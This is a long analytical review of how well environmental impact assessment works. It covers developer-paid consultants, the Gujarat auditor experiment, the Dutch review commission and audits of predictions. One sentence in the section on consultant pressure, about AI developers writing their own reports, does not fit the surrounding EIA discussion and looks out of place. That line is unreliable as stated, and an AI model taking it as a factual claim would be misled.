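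Measuring how much deterrence there is would take unusual data. A company that abandons a site may have several reasons, such as the price of the land or trouble with its bank. Companies asked afterwards may give answers that flatter themselves. A comparison of the years before and after the Directive took effect would also reflect everything else that changed in those years, and because all the member states had the same deadline, there is no good unaffected group to compare them with.

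A sharper test would use the legal thresholds, such as the 25-hectare limit for quarries. A researcher could list all applications by size and see whether an unusual number fall just below the limit. A cluster there would be good evidence that companies want to avoid the procedure, but it would not show that they had avoided harm, which is the claim that matters.

If authorities seldom refuse projects, refusal can't be the main deterrent. That leaves delay, expense and bad publicity. The Danish cases took 22½ months on average, from 13 for industry to more than 29 for infrastructure. But delay and expense fall on harmless projects as well as harmful ones. A small farmer with a harmless plan may give up, while a large company with a damaging one hires better consultants and waits. EIA would then have affected both decisions without helping the environment.

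Developers may also fear refusal more than they need to. One Danish official suspected that applicants thought a project with serious environmental consequences could not get permission, and said it certainly could if the county wanted it. If many developers share that belief, EIA deters them only until they learn otherwise, and consultants who have handled a dozen cases presumably already know that such projects can be approved.

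Assessment probably has some deterrent effect, and the improvement in Danish farm applications is the best sign of it. But a low refusal rate is not evidence of deterrence, because weak authorities would also refuse few projects. Anyone who argues for deterrence should be able to name kinds of project that have become rarer, or developers who will say on the record what they dropped.

### How the question shapes the answer

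Fewer people credit EIA with an effect as the question gets closer to the environment itself. The clearest example is Sadler's 1996 international survey, which drew heavily on the profession's own association. In that survey, 69% said that EIA was very or moderately influential on decisions, and 72% said the same about the conditions attached to consent. The share was 56% for the redesign of projects and 48% for their location.

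In the same survey, 70% of respondents said that EIA always or often led to better-informed decisions, and 54% said that it always or often prevented damage. Only 33% thought that it regularly reduced impacts as far as was reasonably practical, and 18% thought that it regularly avoided irreversible change.

A 2001 Danish questionnaire drew replies from 209 county staff, county politicians and consultants. About 85% said that the main purpose of EIA was to minimise harm. Only 35% to 50% agreed with each of three statements: that EIA led to better projects, that it made bad projects harder to approve, and that it secured good binding mitigation.

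Words such as "major" also make studies hard to compare. In their three-country study of 18 reports, Wood and colleagues (1996) found modifications in 95% of cases and rated three-quarters of the British ones as of major significance. Three years earlier, Kobus and Lee had found major changes in 11% of their British cases. The gap is more likely to come from the later study's small British sample of six reports, or from a different meaning of "major", than from British developers becoming so much more flexible in three years.

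This helps to explain why Barker and Wood, comparing eight countries, saw no clear trend in how often or how much assessment changed projects. If nearly every project already changes in some respect, the share can hardly rise. Only the size of the changes could show an improvement, and researchers have described size in inconsistent terms.

| Study | Sample | Effect on projects | Effect on the decision |
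|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen and colleagues, Denmark | 36 projects, from files and interviews | 92% changed, 17% more than slightly | No figure |
| Ten Heuvelhof and Nauta, Netherlands | 100 projects, over 600 telephone responses | Influence on design in 52% | Influence on opinions in 68% |
| Wood and Jones, Britain | 40 decisions, from files and interviews | 68% changed | One decision (3%) would have gone the other way |
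| Wood and colleagues, Britain, Germany and Spain | 18 reports | 95% changed | No figure |
| Sadler, international | 324 questionnaires | 56% of respondents saw moderate or strong influence on redesign | 69% saw moderate or strong influence |
| Netherlands Commission for EIA, international | 14 jurisdictions | Over 80% approved with little or no change in six | No refusals in six, 1–20% in eight |

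The officers' own summary reports did not support what they told Wood and Jones, and several other results also suggest that the people involved overstate EIA's influence. In 1996 the British environment department asked two groups similar questions. Of 15 planning officers, 80% said that EIA had much or some influence on the decision. Of 22 people at the bodies consulted, only 37% said so, and nearly as many did not know. The officers were closer to the decision and may have seen more, but they were also describing their own work.

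Ten of the British decisions went to a public inquiry, where a planning inspector hears the arguments and makes a recommendation. All ten inspectors said they had given the EIA findings at least some weight, and several said considerable or substantial weight. But none reported that the findings had changed the project before or during the inquiry, and developers reported a change in only one of the ten cases. Few changes would be expected at this stage, because an inquiry comes late, when positions have hardened. Still, the cases show that an inspector can easily give a report weight without the project changing as a result.

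Jones, Wood and Dipper, in *Environmental assessment in the UK planning process*, looked at 40 British cases and found that the procedure had performed unevenly, yet "the overwhelming response was that it had been of benefit". In Denmark, officials in 10 of 11 interviews named themselves when asked who suggested changes, but neighbours and others directly affected were named just as often.

Officials' answers can also understate the effect of assessment, since Danish officials missed most of the changes made before an application. One half to two-thirds is a fair estimate of the share of projects that change at all, because it draws on developers and documents as well as officials. I would discount figures based on officials' sense of influence more heavily. I trust the low figure for reversed decisions more than the high figures for influence, despite the small sample, because the question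 is specific and a higher figure would have been more flattering.

Counts of changes miss some effects of assessment. Cashmore, Bond and Cobb (2007), in *The Contribution of Environmental Assessment to Sustainable Development*, interviewed 29 people involved in three English projects, all of which went ahead. Surveys for an offshore wind farm found about 100 times as many common scoters, a kind of sea duck, as were thought to live in the region, and the population was then recognised as internationally important. During a project to fill old mine workings, one resident spent some 30 hours a week studying the case and learned enough EU environmental law to contest a screening decision on an unrelated scheme. The researchers deliberately picked well-funded assessments, which they expected to have the widest range of effects. Most assessments have less money and no resident who can give them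 that much time. The study also relied on what people remembered after the decision.

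## Consultants paid by the developer

The developer chooses and pays the consultants who write its EIA report and judge how much harm its project would do. There is little European research on how much this affects their reports, and most of it relies on asking practitioners. The best measurements come from an experiment on pollution audits in India, in which researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors.

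### How the payment could affect a report

Suppose the quarry company asks several consultancies for a price. One warns that the groundwater study needs a full year of readings, and another offers to do it with six months. The company wants permission soon, so it takes the quicker and cheaper offer, which influences the report before anyone starts writing it.

The consultants do the fieldwork and send the company a draft that calls the loss of river water "substantial". The company's manager asks whether that is the right word. The consultants know that the company is planning two more quarries and could hire another firm to assess them. The manager does not have to threaten anybody, and may sincerely think the word is too strong.

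A company has more power over its consultants if it holds back part of their fee. *Deciding over nature* (Williams and Dupuy, 2016), a review of research on corruption and environmental assessment, describes how mining companies in Guatemala pay consultants' costs at the start and their wages once the report is finished. The companies often pay the wages late or not at all, which gives them considerable leverage over the findings.

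Consultants also have reasons to resist pressure from the developer. A firm known for bad reports causes trouble for its clients, because the authority can demand more information and opponents can go to court. The developer doesn't want an obviously bad report either, since it needs one that will get through. Consultants are therefore freest to please their client where officials and neighbours are least likely to notice, such as in the choice between "minor" and "moderate" for an impact. Lee and colleagues found that reports were weakest in predicting impacts and judging their significance, which would fit this explanation, although those are also the hardest parts to write. AI developers write their own reports, so they have no outside consultant who might resist.

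### False data, soft wording and "good enough"

People use the word "bias" for several kinds of conduct, and each needs a different remedy. In the quarry's groundwater chapter, deliberate distortion would mean leaving out the borehole nearest the river because its readings were the worst. Softened wording would mean writing that the flow "may fall slightly in dry months" when the model predicted that the river would lose a third of its water in August. A third kind is aiming only for a report that is good enough. A consultant might want winter readings but not ask the client for more money because the authority accepted six months of data last time, and every sentence in the resulting report could still be true.

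Most of the evidence of deliberate distortion in EIA comes from outside the EU. Williams and Dupuy cite a Human Rights Watch report on India, where consultants wrote what companies wanted to hear and neither the government nor anyone independent verified their data. They also list falsified data and bribes among the risks at each stage of an assessment, but stress that there is little research on how often these occur.

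Softened wording is easier to find in Europe. *Evaluating Pro-Project Bias in EIA*, a 2011 conference presentation by Jones, Garratt and Barker from Manchester, examined the report on a Trump Organisation golf development. It looked for promotion of the project, ambiguous or contradictory predictions, unexplained criteria for significance, and mitigation that did not match the impacts. One chapter of the report predicted a net loss of biodiversity, probably in both the short and the long term, but a later chapter concluded that the development would be good for the diversity of wildlife. The report also claimed that every Trump course suited its natural surroundings.

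Large reports have many authors, so the contradiction might only be bad editing. The advertising is less likely to be an editing mistake, because it is irrelevant to an assessment of this site. But this is one report about one unusually publicity-minded developer, so it cannot show how common such writing is.

### What practitioners say

Jones and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to practitioners and received 35 responses, from 23 consultants, six planners, two people at bodies that authorities must consult, and four people in other roles. Overall, the respondents did not regard bias in favour of projects as a major problem, and they said they considered it in their own work and tried to minimise it. They also thought that people perceived such bias and lacked confidence in reports because of it.

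The respondents named the developer as the main source of bias. They reported that practitioners came under pressure and that reports promoted the project and, to some extent, played down harm. They considered the existing safeguards inadequate and thought report review was the most effective of them. On who should detect bias and act on it, 51% of answers named the competent authority, 36% the consultancy and 13% the developer.

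The survey is decent evidence that clients put pressure on consultants and that some reports play down harm, but it cannot show how many reports do so or how biased they are. Two-thirds of the respondents were consultants judging their own trade, and people who shade their findings without noticing cannot report it. Thirty-five volunteers are also too few to give a reliable percentage, even if they were typical. The consultants' admissions deserve more weight than their reassurances, because they had no obvious reason to invent pressure from clients.

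Interviews better show how the pressure works. For the Swedish doctoral thesis *Strengthening the Practitioner Focus in Environmental Assessment*, Kågström (2016) interviewed 19 consultants about how they decided on the quality of their work. Before the interview, each consultant picked a real case and thought about what had happened and why. A central idea in their accounts was a "level of approval", the quality that decision-makers would generally accept.

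When a report fell below the level the rules required, consultants had a strong position. They could tell the client that the authority would send the report back, and the client would pay for the extra work. Above that level, their arguments were weak, and they had to weigh any improvement against good relations with the client. They had to do enough to protect their professional reputation without doing more than the client wanted. A strong majority of consultants thought the required level fell short of the best quality. Their ideas of what that level was also varied between regions and within them.

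On this account, consultants prevent bad reports but also settle for mediocre ones. The authority has more influence than it may realise, because consultants learn from the work it accepts this year what they can persuade clients to pay for next year. If a county accepts a groundwater chapter based on six months of readings, the next consultant who asks for twelve months will struggle to justify the cost.

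Kågström found that practitioners sometimes left out improvements they thought necessary because they expected others to reject them. When she discussed her results with practitioners in the Netherlands, a few said they had begun to give up trying. A researcher who searched the files for clients overruling their consultants would miss these cases, because the consultant never made the suggestion. The journal article from the same research, *Between 'best' and 'good enough'*, deals mainly with scoping, the stage where such omissions are easiest to overlook.

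Kågström herself worked for a Swedish consulting firm, Tyréns, during the research, and a trust connected with the firm funded the work. She writes that Tyréns did not try to influence the results, but accepts that her wish to stay on good terms with colleagues could have affected her questions. The job also gave her access and helped her judge what was plausible, and her conclusions are unflattering to the profession. She presented them to 23 consultants at one firm, and a strong majority agreed with her. This shows that consultants recognise her description, but nobody compared it with the reports they had written.

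### Whether experience helps

The evidence that experienced consultants write better reports is indirect. Studies that compare reports by experienced and inexperienced authors on similar projects are hard to find. The improvements in reports during the 1990s and in Danish farm applications are consistent with an effect of experience, but both could also have had other causes.

Experience could also limit the quality of reports. A consultant who has written thirty knows more about groundwater than a beginner, but also has a better idea of what the local authority will accept. If Kågström's account is right, experience should make failures rarer without making excellent reports much more common. Testing this would require grading a sample of reports and recording how many each author had written before.

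### The experiment in Gujarat

The most rigorous test of what happens when a company chooses and pays its own assessor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting factories to hire a private audit firm every year. The auditors visited three times a year, measured the pollution in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

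Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Despite these safeguards, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers beforehand that the reports were unreliable. Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), while taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors were therefore evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

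The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a reformed system, and the rest stayed under the existing one.

| | Ordinary audits (240 factories) | Reformed audits (233 factories) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
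| Who checked the readings | The regulator, mostly as a formality | Engineering colleges, which measured a random 20% again without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on how closely the readings matched the check |

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of the ordinary factories without warning the auditors. Under both systems, they could then compare what an auditor reported with what a second team found at the same outlet, usually within a couple of weeks.

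The ordinary auditors had been reporting false readings on a large scale. For particles in chimney smoke, they reported only 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, the auditors reported about 85% of readings as legal, while the colleges found 56%.

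Under the reformed system that gap shrank by about 80%, to roughly five points. Some false reporting continued, with 39% of the particle readings still falling just under the limit when the true share was about 14%. The improvement did not come from picking better auditors. Several firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year, and the same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading when the researchers had assigned them. Comparing the same firms' readings with the colleges' gave a less certain result, because far fewer readings were available.

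Pollution itself also fell. A separate survey measured emissions about six months after the last audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at the factories with reformed audits. The reduction came mainly from water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly moved, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts. They did so because the regulator rarely punished small violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a factory exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit by less than half, so owners of slightly illegal factories had little to fear from an honest report. Part of the average effect also came from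 a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they gave reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The experiment does not show which part of the reform mattered most, because the researchers introduced nearly all of it together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus started in the second year, so the bonus probably helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another, because higher fees without checks would let auditors keep the extra money, and checks without random assignment would leave them with a reason to become known as lenient.

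### What carries over to EIA

The experiment concerned audits of working factories in India, and nobody has run an equivalent test on EIA reports in the EU. The most important difference is that an auditor measures something that already exists, so another team can measure it again ten days later. An EIA report is mostly a forecast, and a second team cannot measure next summer's river flow beside a quarry that the company has not yet dug.

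Some of an EIA report can be checked, however. Consultants count birds, record traffic and measure groundwater to describe the site as it is now, and the forecasts start from these figures. A second team could repeat a random sample of those surveys. Europe could also adopt the price test. If a consultancy charges less for a year of bird surveys than the fieldwork costs, the authority has good reason to ask for the field notes.

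Invented data are probably rarer in EU assessments than they were in Gujarat's old audits, and soft wording and minimal effort are probably more important. People inside the Indian system freely told the researchers that it was broken, while most of the practitioners who answered Jones and colleagues did not consider bias a major problem. European practitioners might be complacent or discreet, but EIA reports are also public, and neighbours and environmental agencies can challenge them.

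The effect on pollution also depended on a regulator that punished the worst offenders. EU authorities can still approve harmful projects, so more honest reports might affect projects less than they affected the factories.

The behaviour of the auditors who worked under both systems carries over best. They had the same staff, training and certificates each time, but reported differently when the terms of their work changed. This makes it doubtful that the EU's rule on "competent experts" can do much about bias, since the Gujarat auditors did not lack competence. Duflo and colleagues see the same problem in India's EIA system, and quote a former environment minister: "The person who is putting up the project will be preparing the report."

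### Certificates and quality marks

Governments and professional bodies have tried certification more than any other remedy. China has licensed EIA practitioners since 1986 and the Belgian region of Flanders has required certification since 1989, while Britain's scheme is voluntary. Bond, Fischer and Fothergill evaluated the EIA Quality Mark in *Progressing quality control in environmental impact assessment beyond legislative compliance*. The Institute of Environmental Management and Assessment (IEMA), a professional body, launched the mark in April 2011.

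A consultancy that wants IEMA's quality mark pays £2,200 to £2,750 to apply and £1,100 to £1,650 a year after that. IEMA's reviewers interview its staff about training and management. They also read one randomly chosen recent report and assess it against criteria that go beyond the legal minimum. If the report raises concerns, they read another, and if the concerns remain, IEMA can demand an improvement plan or remove the firm. The reviewers do not work for any consultancy that could join. The scheme grew from 38 firms at its launch to 56 in 2016, including nearly all of Britain's 25 largest environmental consultancies. Together these firms carried out at least a third of the country's EIAs.

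Bond and colleagues found modest improvements over time in how well the firms' reports complied with the rules and covered the important impacts. Results varied from year to year, and some areas seemed to get slightly worse. Explanations of how the assessment had influenced the project's design did not improve. The researchers say they cannot attribute the improvements to the mark. Firms chose to join, and nobody graded the reports of firms that stayed out. The data came from IEMA, which earns money from the scheme, and one of the three researchers worked there.

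Even a more convincing rise would not have solved the payment problem, because the developer still chooses and pays the consultancy. IEMA's feedback arrives after the report has gone to the authority, and Bond and colleagues accept that the mark has no influence on any individual EIA. The reviewers ask whether a report justifies its methods, but they lack the specialist knowledge to tell that a particular groundwater model was too optimistic. IEMA also has a similar conflict of interest, since the consultancies it judges pay it. Still, it has a reputation to protect, and the random choice of reports is a safeguard, because a firm that regularly submitted careless work would risk losing its place.

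Certifying consultants could allow companies to pay for the use of an expert's good name. Branis made this argument in a 1994 study of the Czech Republic, where the state authorised individual experts (cited in Williams and Dupuy). Codes of conduct have a weakness too, because voluntary rules are hard to enforce.

Certification is still worth having because some bad reports come from people who do not know how to write a good one, and a scheme that trains them and shares examples should help. The Quality Mark requires firms to contribute case studies, articles and talks, and it had collected more than 230 case studies by 2016.

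### Random assignment and a common fund

Gujarat's reform removed the company's power over its assessor. An EU version could require each developer to pay a levy, based on project size, into a fund run by a public body. That body would pick a consultancy at random from those qualified for the type of project and pay it a set fee. The quarry company could no longer look for a consultancy willing to do a six-month groundwater study, or withhold the last instalment of the fee.

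The scheme would have drawbacks that the factory audits did not. Many changes to a project happen while the company is still designing it. A company may be less frank with an assessor it did not choose, or may settle the design before the assessor arrives. The Danish county officials who carried out assessments had no client to please, but they usually started too late to influence the first design.

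Fees would be harder to set as well. One rate could cover the Gujarat audits, which took three day-long visits each, but an offshore wind farm needs far more survey work than a quarry. If the fund paid too little, consultants would skimp on the work, as the Gujarat auditors had. The public body might also want the project to go ahead, particularly if it were a council that hoped for jobs or was building the road itself. In Gujarat the researchers assigned the auditors and raised the money, so the experiment did not test whether a government would run such a fund fairly for ten years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might weaken over time if the checkers began to collude with the auditors.

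Under a cheaper compromise, developers would keep their consultants and the levy would pay for checks. A second team could repeat a random sample of the site surveys without warning, and the authority could publish how well the results agreed, so that careful consultancies would gain a useful reputation. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought $7,300 in benefits, which suggests that checks can cost little compared with the harm they prevent.

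Repeat surveys would deter consultants from inventing data, but not from measuring a river correctly and then calling the loss of a third of its water minor. Challenging that judgment takes an independent reader with enough expertise to disagree. In the Netherlands, a standing commission does this job.

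## The Dutch commission that reviews reports independently

The Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment (NCEA, or Commissie mer in Dutch) has reviewed EIA reports since 1987. In recent years it has found essential information missing from about nine reports in ten. Outside experts evidently notice gaps that developers, consultants and authorities miss or accept. There is much less evidence that the commission's reviews change authorities' decisions.

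### How the commission works

The commission has a statutory basis, but its advice does not bind the authority that decides whether a project goes ahead, as Laeven (2012), speaking for the commission, explained in *EIA/SEA quality review in the Netherlands*. For each case, its secretariat assembles a group of experts from universities, research institutes and consultancies. In 2024, 164 experts worked on 155 pieces of advice, according to the commission's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2024* (Commissie mer, 2026). The group visits the site and, on request, considers the public's comments, but it does not write any part of the EIA report.

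If the invented quarry were in the Netherlands, the authority could ask for advice at the scoping stage, before anyone drilled a borehole. A hydrologist in the group might say that the river needs a full year of readings, which would help the company's consultants persuade their client to pay for them. The advice would also tell the company what the commission would look for later.

Once the report was finished, the group would check whether it contained enough information for the authority to give the environment full weight in its decision. If the report had only six months of readings, and the river's summer flow depended on the missing six months, the group would say that essential information was missing and explain how to supply it. The authority could then have the company add to the report and ask the commission to review it again, or decide without doing either.

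The developer does not choose the reviewers. Since mid-2014 the authority has had to pay for the advice, so the payment problem that affects consultants is much weaker here. Some of it remains because an authority that expects criticism can skip advice that the law does not require, and some of the experts come from consultancies that may compete with the report's authors. In March 2025 the newspaper *Trouw* accused the commission of giving in to pressure from Schiphol, Amsterdam's main airport. Commissie mer's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026) lists the article among the year's press coverage. The accusation alone does not show that the commission gave in, but reviewers of very large projects need to be able to withstand such pressure.

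### A review of the Borssele nuclear plant

Dutch law requires the Borssele nuclear power plant to close by 2033. The government wants to amend the Nuclear Energy Act to keep it open longer, and first had to have the environmental effects assessed in outline. The commission published an interim review in October 2024. An English version, NCEA's *Lifetime extension for the Borssele nuclear power plant* (2025), followed in January under the Espoo Convention, a treaty on environmental effects that cross borders.

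The commission had three main criticisms, summarised in its annual report for 2024. The purpose of the amendment was unclear, and so was its place in wider decisions about nuclear energy. The commission thought the government should weigh whether the country needed nuclear power before changing the law. The environmental report also had to consider other large energy projects planned for the region, including two new nuclear plants, energy storage and high-voltage lines, because these and Borssele could affect one another.

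The last criticism was the most serious. The minister had proposed extending the plant's life by ten years, twenty years or indefinitely, but the long technical studies of whether it could run safely for longer were unfinished. The commission concluded that nobody could show even in outline that a longer life would be safe without those studies, so the new law could not include a well-founded closing date.

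The commission identified what parliament could not yet know, without saying that the plant was unsafe or should close. It did so before the final report, while the government could still change the order of its decisions. In a memorandum on designing a review system for Burundi, NCEA argued that independent review helps most where the authority and the developer share an interest, as they did here, because the authority may have made up its mind in advance.

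The commission does sometimes approve a report. In the same year it reviewed a report on Nederwiek 3, a cable that will bring power ashore from an offshore wind area. The report compared four routes and eleven sites for a converter station. All four routes would harm nature, often temporarily, but the commission considered the research thorough and the information sufficient. A report can therefore pass even if the project does harm, as long as the authority knows about the harm.

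### How many reports are incomplete

The commission found important shortcomings in 56% of reports in 2009, 51% in 2010 and 55% in 2011, according to figures a minister quoted in a parliamentary paper on Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site. The figures for 2018 to 2021 come from *Monitoring mer 2021* (Onneweer, 2022), a study by the consultancy TAUW for the infrastructure ministry. The 2022 figure comes from *Onderzoek naar oorzaken van het ontbreken van essentiële informatie in milieueffectrapporten* (2024), a study by the consultancy Royal HaskoningDHV of why information is missing.

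| Year | Reports reviewed for the first time | Essential information missing | Supplemented reports reviewed | Complete after the supplement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 130 | 55% | No figure | No figure |
| 2018 | 70 | 47 (67%) | 25 | 19 |
| 2019 | 48 | 44 (92%) | 15 | 9 |
| 2020 | 53 | 42 (79%) | 18 | 10 |
| 2021 | 87 | 79 (91%) | 18 | 6 |
| 2022 | 46 | 42 (91%) | No figure | No figure |
| 2024 | No figure | No figure | 25 | 8 |
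| 2025 | 68 | 62 (91%) | 17 | 3 |

The commission calls a report incomplete if it has even one essential gap, whereas the Lee and Colley checklist allows some omissions. These figures therefore don't mean that Dutch reports are far worse than those in the eight-country sample of the 1990s.

The rise since 2011 does not prove that quality fell either, because the mix of reports changed. In 2011 the commission found essential shortcomings in 84% of reports on intensive livestock farming. By 2021, 47 of the 87 reports it reviewed were about plans alone, such as a city's long-term strategy for land use. Plans come under a separate EU directive. They leave many choices open, so it is harder to say how much detail their reports need.

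Officials often disagree with the commission about what is essential. Royal HaskoningDHV interviewed 12 people from competent authorities, and eight gave this as an important reason for the gaps. Some said the commission asked for information that was interesting but unnecessary for the decision. In a survey of 37 officials, the most common explanation, chosen by 17, was that the subject matter was complex. But 15 said that authorities did not see the value of the report, which is more convincing because it reflects badly on their own side.

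The same survey asked officials how often information had been missing from reports they had worked on. Of the 30 who answered, 16 said in fewer than a quarter of cases. The commission's figure for 2022 was 91%. These officials may have handled unusually good reports, forgotten some of the criticism, or never accepted it. Royal HaskoningDHV did not investigate the difference or ask developers or consultants for their views.

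### What happens to the gaps

A 91% failure rate at first review would matter little if authorities repaired every gap before deciding. Reports on complex decisions are seldom right the first time, and about two-thirds of the interviewees in Arcadis' *Milieueffectrapporten in Nederland* (2020), an earlier consultancy study for the ministry, saw gaps and repairs as a normal part of producing a good report.

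Between 2018 and 2021, the commission confirmed about one repair for every five reports it found incomplete. It found 212 reports incomplete, reviewed 76 supplements and judged 44 of those supplements complete. The ratio is rough because some supplements belonged to reports from earlier years. The share of supplements judged complete has also fallen, from 19 of 25 in 2018 to 3 of 17 in 2025.

Onneweer's team interviewed the authorities responsible for 20 of the incomplete reports from 2021 that never went back to the commission. Twelve said they had followed the advice in full, four in part and four not at all. The four that followed it in part all left out advice on nitrogen pollution, which damages protected habitats and takes a lot of work to calculate. They thought the extra research would not change their decision.

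Following the advice seldom changed the plan itself. In 11 of the 12 cases, the authority added information or reworded the decision without changing the plan. In the other, the advice showed that the plan broke legal limits, a serious fault that the authority had missed, so the authority would have to alter the plan. One case in 20 is a small effect, but the fault it caught was serious.

These are the authorities' own accounts, and the researchers did not check whether the additions dealt with the commission's criticisms. TAUW had written two of the 20 reports, but it used interviewers who had not worked on them.

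Publishing the advice gives an authority a reason to improve a report before the first review, but it can also discourage the authority from returning for a second. In the interviews, all eight authorities that had not fully followed the advice expected a second review to find the report incomplete again. Several said that another negative finding would look bad and make it harder to go ahead with the project.

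### Comparing the Netherlands with Britain

If independent review had a large effect on decisions, EIA should work noticeably better in the Netherlands than in Britain, which has no equivalent commission. *The effectiveness of EIA as an instrument for environmental governance* (Arts, Runhaar and colleagues, 2012) compares 25 years of practice in the two countries, using a literature review and an online survey of EIA professionals. It examines how far EIA had raised environmental awareness and brought environmental values into decisions.

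They found EIA about equally effective in both countries at bringing environmental concerns into decisions. They had expected a bigger difference because the two systems have different forms of governance, and called for research into why there wasn't one. The older counts of changed projects, including the 1997 Dutch study, don't show the Dutch system doing better either.

This result counts against the claim that the commission transforms decisions, but it is only weak evidence that the commission has no effect. Professionals judge their own system against their expectations, and Dutch respondents who are used to expert review may expect more. Their answers also depend on their jobs. An Arcadis review of a decade of Dutch studies found that consultants were more positive about EIA than advisers working for authorities.

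Even a clear Dutch lead would not have shown that the commission was responsible, because Dutch law differed from the EU minimum in other ways too. NCEA lists three deliberate additions: scoping with wide public participation and the commission's advice, a duty to describe alternatives including the one least harmful to the environment, and compulsory review. Any of these might have led to better Dutch decisions. Strengths in British practice, such as planning officers who pressed developers for more information, could also have hidden a real benefit from review.

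Later research has not separated these influences. *The effectiveness of environmental assessment in Flanders* (Runhaar, Gommers and colleagues, 2019) compared surveys from four countries. In all four, respondents thought that assessment worked mainly because it was legally required. The other mechanisms seemed to vary between countries, and the researchers recommended detailed case studies over attempts to isolate single factors.

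### How the compulsory role shrank

Parliament and government have since removed much of what made the Dutch system unusual. According to EUFJE, a forum of European environmental judges, Dutch law had two procedures from 2010. The commission's review was optional for simpler projects, which followed a limited procedure, and compulsory for plans and complex projects, which followed an extended one. Scoping advice became optional in both.

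Fees for the commission's advice followed in mid-2014. NCEA's *Annual report 2015* says the commission issued about 25% fewer pieces of advice in 2015 than in 2014, and attributes the continuing decline to both the fees and the narrower legal duty. Arcadis also found that fees had reduced voluntary requests. It could not conclude that this had made reports worse, but it found that declining expertise within authorities had lowered their quality.

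The largest change came in 2024, when the Environment and Planning Act ended compulsory review for projects and kept it for plans. The proposal had met opposition in the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer) during the 2016–17 session. One senator complained that too many reports were already inadequate and asked what the law meant by "competent experts", a vague phrase that also appears in the EU Directive.

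The commission has kept getting work, and authorities evidently value its advice enough to pay for it when they don't have to. It issued 60 compulsory and 79 voluntary pieces of advice in 2023, according to NCEA's *Annual report 2023*. In 2024 it issued 54 compulsory and 101 voluntary ones, and the total was the same in 2025.

Voluntary requests have not necessarily replaced compulsory review of projects. Most voluntary advice concerns the preparation of a report or an interim version, and reviews of supplements account for 9 of the 22 extra requests. The commission was also busy with energy projects and municipal plans. The share of finished project reports that no independent expert reads would be a more useful figure, but nobody knows it because the Netherlands has no central register of EIA reports. When Onneweer's team asked 97 authorities about 2021, the 50 that replied counted 20 reports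 that had not gone to the commission, and the true number must be higher.

The government acknowledged in a letter on Officiële bekendmakingen that its own quality baseline also covers only reports the commission reviewed. Comparing project reports from before and after independent review became optional in 2024 could show what review contributes, but someone would have to grade the unreviewed reports as well.

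### The argument from behavioural research

Legal scholars who draw on psychology have another objection to the narrower role. They argue that even an honest, competent official will misjudge a report that shows only one side, because people form opinions from the information in front of them, even when they know it is partial. One-sided information can also make them more confident. An official who already favours the quarry may look for evidence that supports it, or underestimate harm because it would be unwelcome.

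Training does little against some of these habits, and experts have them too. The scholars propose three remedies: access to expertise, discussion in groups whose members first think separately, and regular feedback on whether forecasts came true. The commission provides the first and contributes to the second. An official who handles one EIA every two years can draw on people who read them constantly. Several specialists are also more likely than one official to notice a trick that interviewees in the Netherlands described, in which a summary marks serious harm in a soothing pale blue. An interviewee from the commission said it looks for summaries whose plus and minus signs do not match the text.

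On this view, Dutch law now does less to counter bias at each point. Project reports no longer need independent review. An authority can no longer start scoping unless the developer asks for it, and it no longer has to write a monitoring report. The scholars think it unlikely that people will do voluntarily what the law no longer requires. Compulsory reviews fell after 2010, from over 250 in 2009 to about 50 in 2019, while voluntary ones stayed roughly level.

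The psychology is plausible, and Peterson's experiment with group grading supports group review. But most of the experiments did not involve EIA officials, and the Dutch evidence comes from 11 interviews in December 2019, before the latest law took effect. The rise in voluntary advice in 2024 also suggests that legal duty is not the only reason authorities seek advice. A direct test would give officials the same flawed report with and without the commission's review, and compare the conditions they attach to consent.

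## Checking predictions and promised measures after construction

The Dutch commission reads a report before the authority decides, so it can judge whether a forecast is well grounded but not whether it will come true. Researchers have seldom gone back after construction to find out. A British audit could test only 56% of the predictions, and it found most of those about right. Checks on promised mitigation have given worse results, especially for measures that need care long after construction.

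### How an audit works

An auditor first copies every prediction out of the EIA report. For each one, the auditor decides whether evidence could show it to be right or wrong, looks for measurements made since work began, and compares them with the prediction.

In the report on the invented quarry, the consultants predicted that the river's flow "may fall slightly in dry months". The auditor has to stop at the second step, because "may" fits any result, including no fall at all, and "slightly" has no agreed size. If the flow fell by a tenth, the company could call that slight and an angler could call it serious, and neither would be misreading the prediction.

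Suppose a more careful consultant had predicted that by the fifth year of digging, the average August flow at the village bridge would be 5% to 10% below its usual 200 litres a second. To check this, the auditor needs gauge readings at the bridge from before and after the digging started. If the gauge shows an average of 150 litres a second in the fifth August, the flow has fallen by 25% and the prediction looks badly wrong.

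But the summer may have been dry. If a similar river nearby, with no quarry beside it, ran 15% below its usual level that month, the village river would have carried about 170 litres even without the quarry. In that case the quarry took about 20 litres, or 12%, and the auditor could fairly call the prediction nearly accurate.

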